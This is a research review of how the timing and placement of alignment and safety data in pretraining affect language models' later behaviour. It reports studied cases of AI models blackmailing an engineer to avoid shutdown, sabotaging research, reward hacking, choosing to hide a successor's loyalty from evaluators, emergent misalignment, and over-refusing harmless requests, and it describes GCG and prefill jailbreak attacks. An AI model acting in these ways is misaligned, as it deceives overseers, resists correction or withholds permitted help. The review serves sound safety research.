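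The analogy is better for fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, where a model might lose its good conduct as a side effect. Even there, loss may be a poor measure of conduct. A model could keep a low loss on essays about honesty and still deceive its users, or its loss on them could rise without making it less honest. The closest evidence in these experiments is on instruction following, and it is mixed. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure improved the frontier for Tulu 3 but not for FLAN. Tulu 3 includes some safety examples, but the reported loss covers the whole mix. Experiments with safety data can measure conduct directly after harmless fine-tuning.

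In both studies, the model also trained on the same early data again in the next stage. A developer who puts stories about trustworthy AI systems into pretraining usually then trains the model on conversations, which look quite different. Early exposure would have to help the model learn a disposition that the stories and conversations share. The OLMo 2 result, in which the model retained familiar examples longer, is encouraging on this point but does not test it.

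All the later training in these studies was also supervised, with the model learning to predict given text. Most assistants go through preference training and reinforcement learning as well, which reward a model for its own answers and could weaken early learning in other ways. The models were also small, and the largest in Feng's controlled experiments was pretrained on only 20 billion tokens.

In these experiments, "early" exposure means exposure throughout pretraining. The models trained on music data mixed with general text until pretraining ended, so the results do not show that data confined to the first part of a run would have the same effect. In *Hubble*, a model that saw its inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. Skills and exact wording may fade differently, but the experiments on early exposure do not support removing the relevant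 data after the start of pretraining.

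## Documents about AI behaviour placed throughout or late

Tice and colleagues tested how the timing of documents about AI systems affects a model's behaviour. They trained language models from scratch and added these documents throughout the run, in midtraining only, or in a short phase at the very end. All the models then had the same post-training. Adding the documents at the very end changed the base model most. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout scored about as well as the one trained on them at the end, but it had used eleven times as many of them.

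### The alignment prior

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it describing systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If the speaker in a prompt is an AI assistant, a base model predicts what such a character would probably do. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly because they learned from their training data to predict bad behaviour from AI systems.

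Tice and colleagues define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it plays a particular character. The prior depends on both the model and the character, so one model could have a different prior for an AI assistant than for a human accountant. Post-training starts from this prior and changes it.

The test of the prior for AI assistants uses 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. In one of them, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' specification, even if its own preferences are lost. Or it can make the successor loyal to its own values and hide this from evaluators. The second option is the misaligned one, though it would help a model pursue almost any goal. Each question appears in four formats, with the options in both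 orders, and the score is how often the model chooses the misaligned option.

Reversing the options matters because small models often favour one position. A model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. A score near 50% is therefore poor evidence that a model is inclined to misbehave.

### What the documents changed in the base models

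The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action, and has reasons for rejecting the alternative. The documents are written as research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. A second set, of similar size, shows AIs taking the misaligned action. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

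The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option. For the filtered model, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining data.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents, % | Questions without, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary plus misaligned documents | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary plus aligned documents | 9 | 6 |

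Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The filtered model's results support the idea that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the misaligned documents raised the score only slightly, and only on the questions they matched.

The 45% baseline is close to chance, and the model trained on ordinary data also had the strongest preference for one answer position. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning which answer an AI assistant is supposed to give. That would still change the alignment prior as Tice and colleagues define it, but it is a smaller achievement than correcting a model that consistently gave misaligned answers.

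The textbook questions are also a fairly easy test of generalization, since the same model wrote them in the same format about many of the same risks. Training on two collections of fiction, which were less like the questions, gave much worse results. One collection rewrote classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and it contained 881 million tokens, more than the late models received in aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction uses too many tokens on plot and scenery, or that models of this size cannot apply its lessons to high-stakes choices. The aligned documents barely changed the models' scores on the main personality traits, so their effect seems fairly narrow.

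### Throughout the run, in midtraining or at the very end

The model trained on synthetic documents throughout received about 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The midtraining-only model received just the same 500 million. The final-phase model finished ordinary midtraining, then went through continual pretraining on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed midtraining data. This last phase made up about 0.2% of the base model's training.

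Post-training consisted of two passes through 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, followed by preference training. The table gives the misaligned choices on questions with matching documents. The last column shows results for post-trained models given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Aligned documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model, % | Post-trained, % | With instruction, % |
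|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Final phase only | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Before post-training, placing the documents late had a larger effect than placing them throughout, even though it used less data. Post-training then removed a larger share of the late models' lead over the baseline. Without the instruction, the model with documents throughout kept 61% of its lead, compared with 45% for the final-phase model and 28% for the midtraining-only model.

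The closest comparison is between the model that saw documents throughout and the one that saw them only in midtraining, because both had the same synthetic data in midtraining. Adding 5 billion tokens of documents to pretraining made the base model's score slightly worse but the post-trained model's score much better. The early music data in Feng and colleagues' first experiment had a similar effect, with almost no benefit at first and a clear one after further training. In both cases, the models with early exposure also saw more of the relevant data in total, so the benefit could come from the amount of data rather than from seeing it early.

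The two late models had equal amounts of synthetic data. Their learning rates rose to the same peak and fell to zero along the same kind of curve, so the average step on a synthetic document was about the same size. The models differed in how concentrated the synthetic documents were and how late they appeared. These documents made up 1% of the midtraining data but half of the final phase, which lasted only about 240 steps. The concentrated final phase did better both before and after post-training. This is some evidence against the view that diluting the documents protects what a model learns from them, although the final phase's later timing may also have helped.

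The two-point difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to rank the placements. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they cover only differences between question formats. Each model was trained only once, so the effect of a different random seed is unknown. Tice and colleagues also trained a parallel set of models on filtered data. In that set, the final-phase model did better than the one with documents throughout, at 11.9% against 15.6%, and the midtraining-only model was again the worst, at 20.4%.

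These results give developers a good practical reason to add documents late, since a billion tokens of extra training on an existing model achieved about as much as a new run. They do not show whether early placement makes the effect more durable. Testing that would require models with the same number of synthetic tokens in each position, such as 500 million spread through the run and 500 million at the end. The late models also reached their final scores fairly early in midtraining, so even 500 million tokens may be more than they needed.

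Base-model scores can also understate an effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put data about a desired character into pretraining from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the misalignment score was only 2.8 points below that of an ordinary model, but the gap grew to 18.2 points after post-training designed to bring out the character. In Tice and colleagues' models, the gaps shrank after post-training, perhaps because the post-training data covered dangerous requests and toxic language, while the documents were about deception and the pursuit of power.

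### Misaligned documents at each stage

The same timing experiment gave a stranger result with misaligned documents. The table again shows misaligned choices on the questions that have matching documents, asked without the extra instruction.

| Misaligned documents | Base model, % | Post-trained, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
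| Final phase only | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Documents placed late in pretraining made the base models much worse, and about ten points of that harm remained after post-training. But the model with misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up better than the baseline, including on the textbook questions and with every system prompt.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Earlier research on toxic text found something similar. But post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's score had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents at the same rate. The researchers found no error in their set-up that would explain this.

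*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared spreading misaligned data evenly through pretraining with increasing its share over time. Both models were about equally misaligned when pretraining ended. After fine-tuning on aligned examples, the model trained with the increasing share gave less probability to misaligned answers on prompts designed to elicit them. Misalignment was easier to correct here when more of the data came late, whereas in Tice and colleagues' experiment the late documents did the most lasting harm. A gradual increase is quite different from a sudden block at the end, but the conflicting results are a reason not to base a training recipe on either. There is not yet a case for adding stories of AI misconduct to pretraining in the hope that post-training will make them useful.

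### Capability costs and harmless fine-tuning

Models trained with aligned documents scored slightly lower on tests of general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the average score after post-training was 49% for the baseline, 45% for the model with documents throughout, and 47% for both late models. The losses varied by benchmark. The model with documents throughout scored 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the baseline, while the late models lost six points on MMLU.

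Among the models trained on filtered data, the one given aligned documents throughout pretraining scored almost the same on ARC-Easy as the one given none, but 24% rather than 35% on grade-school mathematics. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, and it is hard to tell how much the documents caused. The documents could plausibly lower scores by a few points, but the experiment cannot show whether one placement lowers them more than another.

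Tice and colleagues also tested whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the effect. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model's misalignment score stayed close to where post-training had left it, although Ji and colleagues' account of elasticity predicts that the models would drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

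This result is encouraging for developers whose customers will fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks. But the baseline did not drift either, so the test does not show that the documents protect against drift. Testing that would require fine-tuning that damages the baseline.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining data consistently reduced the rate of misalignment. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

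A good alignment prior is therefore not a general defence against later harmful training. Documents written for this specific problem have had more success. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that may misbehave for research purposes in a special "quarantine" mode but behave well everywhere else. They invented a token for this mode so that its meaning would come only from the documents. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

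The model trained with the documents gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for one trained without them, and its average score on broader tests of misalignment was 17% instead of 41%. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour. A simpler method, telling the model in plain words during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, did at least as well and needs no midtraining.

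*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) applied a related idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task. It used about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The documents were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from forming a general self-image as a bad actor, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

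### How much ordinary training achieves

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, an essay written before these experiments, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like an AI from science fiction.

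Tice and colleagues' comparison models give this argument some support. Without the extra instruction, the public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models chose the misaligned option 17.3% and 15.2% of the time. That is about as good as the models trained with aligned documents, though OLMo's developers had added no such documents. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 scored 7.7%, slightly better than the 9.3% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. The OLMo models had several trillion tokens of training and fuller post-training. The improvement from 35% to 13% is therefore measured against a weak baseline, and the documents might add much less to a stronger model.

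The questions are also easy for frontier models. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear intended answers, so a capable model can get a perfect score by recognizing those answers, regardless of what it would do with real tools and a real opportunity.

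### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, this time with reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues had left out. The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on 340 million tokens of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then gave all three fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

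The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. The order mostly disappeared in conversations and on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The aligned documents gave better results on a test of blackmail, but the misaligned ones gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores across the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

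In most of the conversational tests, models trained on either kind of document did better than models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that simply training on text about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models. This, along with the odd result for misaligned documents placed throughout pretraining, is a reason to doubt that models just copy the characters in their training data.

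Anthropic has had better results. Between pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's character. In one test, the model learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the engineer responsible. Training on a large collection of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail.

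Just 14 million tokens of Anthropic's stories significantly reduced misalignment in tests of this kind, whereas Tice and colleagues' fiction had little effect. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories explained the characters' reasoning. Either difference could explain the better result. Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence that a prior belongs to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test of research sabotage when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

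To test persistence, Anthropic put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The effects of documents about good conduct may last longer when later training also rewards such conduct.

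Anthropic says it has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that at least one leading developer considers them worth using. The improvement in those models is weaker evidence that the techniques work, because the company changed its fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the same documents earlier in pretraining, so their results support late placement but don't show that it is best.

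### When later examples conflict with the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examined what happens when post-training encourages different behaviour from the documents. Its models, with up to 110 billion parameters, assigned crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was behind the choices.

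After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two motives conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The reverse test produced a smaller drop in cost-minimizing choices, from 92% to 46%, possibly because "choose the cheapest" is a much simpler rule to learn than a seven-clause charter.

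The other 98% of the examples did not mention the motive, so those 164 were the only direct evidence about it in fine-tuning. Real post-training data would usually contain many examples that support the intended values and some that conflict with them. Even so, a few flawed examples are hard to avoid in a large dataset, and this experiment suggests that a much larger volume of earlier documents will not necessarily outweigh them.

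The documents were also a limited substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two, the largest model followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, up from 19% without charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed examples of those two clauses being applied from the documents and left only descriptions.

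Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. Most of these comparisons used one training run each, and the task is much simpler than the conduct developers care about. But the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the effects of such documents can fade under reinforcement learning that does not reward the same behaviour.

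The change did not show up in conversation. The model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. When another model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. A developer who checks only a model's statements about its values could therefore wrongly conclude that the documents still governed its choices after post-training.

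## When to begin safety data in pretraining

Safety data, such as dialogues in which an assistant declines to write malware and explains why, teach a model to recognize harmful content and avoid producing it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data began, whereas Tice and colleagues compared documents about AI conduct placed throughout training with the same kind of documents placed late. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models had usually trained on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of the run, before safety data began. Starting safety data immediately worked best when the generation method used a tag that the model had learned to associate with harmful text.

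### Safety data from the first step

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, were early to argue for addressing safety during pretraining rather than leaving it to fine-tuning, which they describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. In their most successful method, they automatically scored the training text for problems such as toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage. The model learned from both kinds of text, and users could request the good kind by starting a prompt with the "good" marker. In models of roughly 100 million parameters, this produced less toxic text than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same preferences.

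In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had another language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

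The table shows how often models gave harmful answers after safety training and then fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Each row from the third on adds one kind of data to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 |

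Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. They suggest that a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. Before further training on mathematics, all the models they compared gave almost no harmful answers, so a developer testing them then would have missed the difference. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with music data, where the effect of early exposure appeared only after further training.

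Maini and colleagues also inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful passages and used it to steer generation. After the mathematics training, the rate of harmful answers was about 8% when the tags had appeared in pretraining and about 30% when they had appeared only in instruction tuning. However, the model with tags in pretraining had also trained on far more tagged text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

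### Three starting points

Sam and colleagues used the same model size and kinds of data, and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. Safety data entered the mix at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and stayed until the end. Until that point, the model trained only on safe text. A comparison model trained only on safe text for the whole run. Only some versions of the mix included harmful text marked with the tag.

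They generated answers in two ways. In ordinary sampling, the software picks each token at random from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities. The second method, SafeBeam, keeps ten partial answers at once and extends each with several likely next tokens. For every extended answer, it checks the probability the model assigns to the harmful-content tag as the next token. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the ten most likely answers from the rest. The tag doesn't have to appear in the answer.

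SafeBeam therefore works only if the model has learned what the tag means. It also requires control over generation, which developers have when they run the model on their own servers but lose when they publish the weights.

### The safest start under each method

Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure". The table shows which starting point gave the safest model in each test.

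| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result. The start time of safety data mattered most after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and knowledge from safe text before it trains on safety data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

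With SafeBeam, an immediate start worked best against ordinary harmful requests but not against GCG attacks. GCG optimizes an attack's wording against a particular model, which is a different problem from an ordinary harmful request.

The experiment is better evidence that safety data help than it is about exactly when to add them. Each pretraining run took 32 high-end processors six to seven days, so repeating every run would have been expensive. Without repeats, a small difference between starting at 20% and starting at 60% of pretraining could be chance. Comparing against purely safe text also makes the safety data look more helpful than comparing against unfiltered web text would, since unfiltered text did better than safe text in Maini and colleagues' test.

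### Separating safe from harmful text inside the model

To see how start time affected the network's activations, Sam and colleagues recorded them at the last token of safe and harmful texts. They then trained a linear probe, a logistic regression classifier, to classify each text as safe or harmful from its activations alone. They trained the probe on 500 safe and 500 harmful texts, labelled by GPT-4o-mini, and scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful text as more harmful than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

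Models given safety data earlier in pretraining separated the texts slightly better without the tag and clearly better with it. The model trained on tagged text from the beginning had the highest score. The same trend appeared in the first and middle layers, though the final layer separated the texts best.

This helps explain why starting safety data immediately works best with SafeBeam. If harmful text produces a distinctive pattern of activations, the model can predict the tag more accurately, so SafeBeam can discard harmful answers more reliably. But the model that best distinguished harmful text from safe text was not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can represent this difference without using it when choosing the next word.

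### Refusals of harmless requests and general ability

A model can look safe because it refuses too much, so Sam and colleagues also tested whether models declined harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process. Under ordinary sampling, models that started safety data at 0% or 20% did slightly better on this test. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models gave were more helpful.

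The drawbacks of the safety data themselves are less clear. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal, and on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics their model performed about as well as one trained on unfiltered text. But when the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* team later tested the published model, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own fine-tuning to its base model instead, the rate fell to 17.3%, but the model became easier to attack. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the original fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also warns that safety pretraining can reduce general usefulness, and proposes transferring the safe behaviour to stronger ordinary models instead.

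### Start time and quantity

Each model kept receiving safety data until the end of pretraining, so models that started earlier also received more of it. The table shows how the 600 billion tokens in each run were divided. The last column counts all tokens in the mix, only some of which are safety data.

| Safety data begin | Safe text only, billion tokens | Mix with safety data, billion tokens |
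|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 |
| 20% | 120 | 480 |
| 60% | 360 | 240 |
| Never | 600 | 0 |

The model that started at 0% trained on the safety mix for two and a half times as many tokens as the one that started at 60%. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that the experiments do not control for this difference. Sam and colleagues reply that the effects do not rise steadily with quantity. If they did, starting at 0% would have been safest everywhere, but under ordinary sampling it was often less safe than starting at 20%.

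This reply rules out the simplest explanation, that more safety data always make a safer model, but quantity could still matter. For example, there could be a best amount, beyond which rewritten and tagged text displaces too much ordinary text. The reply is also weakest for the results where starting at 0% did win. A model trained on more tagged text has had more practice at predicting the tag, which could by itself explain both the SafeBeam results and the clearer separation inside the network.

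All three models with safety data had the same kind of mix for the final 40% of the run. Bergsma and colleagues' curves suggest that a finished model usually retains late data best, so all three had safety data in what may be the most valuable positions. Comparing the models that started at 0% and at 20% shows the effect of adding safety data to the first fifth of a run that includes it later anyway. It doesn't show the effect of safety data that appears only in the first fifth. Testing that would require one model that receives safety data only early and another that receives the same number of safety tokens only late.

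### Two versions of the conclusion

The earlier version emphasizes the advantage of starting early. According to its conclusion, the clearest result is that models were more robust after harmless fine-tuning when safety data began at 0% or 20% of pretraining. Its discussion of base models first claims that earlier starts consistently improve safety, but then reports that the safest base models under ordinary sampling were those whose safety data began at 20% or 60%.

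The abstract of the later version instead concludes that no single start time is best in every setting. It recommends a short initial phase of safe text for ordinary sampling and an immediate start for generation that uses the tag. This describes the results better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites the paper as evidence that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models. The claim is true of most of the SafeBeam results, and all three start times were better than no safety data, but it is misleading as general advice to start at the first token.

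### The same comments throughout or at the end

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to separating timing from quantity. The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, split evenly by token count between harmful and harmless documents. The comments average 53 tokens and discuss the preceding text in light of a written list of values. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another with exactly the same comments only in the final stage.

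After identical fine-tuning, the model with comments throughout pretraining chose risky actions in dilemmas about AI conduct about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and scored about 14 points higher on the hardest questions about the intended values. The model with late comments did as well or slightly better at resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers. Timing seems to have mattered more for choices about values than for refusing harmful requests.

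The advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, so it may depend on scale. It also did not extend to dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from humans, where the model with no comments chose the risky action least often.

The two runs used the same number of comments but differed in other ways. The comments made up about 0.55% of the tokens in the run that spread them throughout pretraining, but in the other run's final stage they were the only text the model learned to predict. That stage lasted about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the ordinary final stage it replaced, and the learning rate fell to zero during it. Dilution, the amount of ordinary text at the end or the learning rate could explain some of the difference in results. As in Sam and colleagues' experiment, no model was trained on the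 comments only early in pretraining.

After further training on chemistry texts, all the models became less aligned on the value questions and dilemmas, but those with comments throughout kept their lead. On direct harmful requests, every model's rate of harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%.

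That seems to conflict with the durable refusals in Maini and colleagues' models, but their pretraining data included explicit refusals of harmful requests, while the comments mostly expressed values. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), models given safety data late, during midtraining, remained hard to attack after harmless fine-tuning with no safety examples. Some safety training can therefore last without an early start, although starting early may still help.

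### Safety verdicts after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, spread safety data even more evenly. They divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and added a verdict from a small classifier after each one. The verdict was either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and unsafe verdicts included a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, they also added an end-of-text marker so the model would learn to stop. Fine-tuning examples had verdicts in the same format, and the finished model checked its own answers as it wrote them.

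Verdicts are added to safe text because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in an invented medical world. The models could learn that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but were not supposed to name a drug when someone asked how to cause heart failure. Even after the researchers removed every example of such answers, an attack that supplied the first word of the answer obtained harmful information 31% of the time. Harmless fine-tuning raised the rate to 43%. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated the problem, but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. With regular verdicts, the two attacks succeeded 8% and 2% of the time, and accuracy was 75%.

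They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text containing hundreds of millions of verdicts. To measure the effect of pretraining, they compared it with a model that saw verdicts only in fine-tuning. The model that saw verdicts throughout identified 91% of unsafe answers and the other 80%, though the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both remained safe after harmless fine-tuning. As fine-tuning on harmful examples continued, the model that had learned verdicts only in fine-tuning soon stopped producing them, while the other was much more likely to continue.

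This is good evidence that practising a safety behaviour throughout pretraining can make it harder to remove. But the comparison again changes both timing and quantity, because fine-tuning contains far fewer passages than pretraining. Li and colleagues did not compare different start times or concentrate the same verdicts in one part of pretraining. Larger models that learned to give verdicts only in fine-tuning gave more accurate ones, which closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that adding verdicts only to a later part of pretraining might preserve much of the benefit at lower cost, but they have not tested this.

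The protection also depended on who controlled the fine-tuning. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and started each answer with the marker that introduces a verdict. With both measures, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without either, as when anyone can download and retrain the weights, it did so for 79.5% of requests, and even harmless fine-tuning raised the harmful-answer rate from zero to about 21%.
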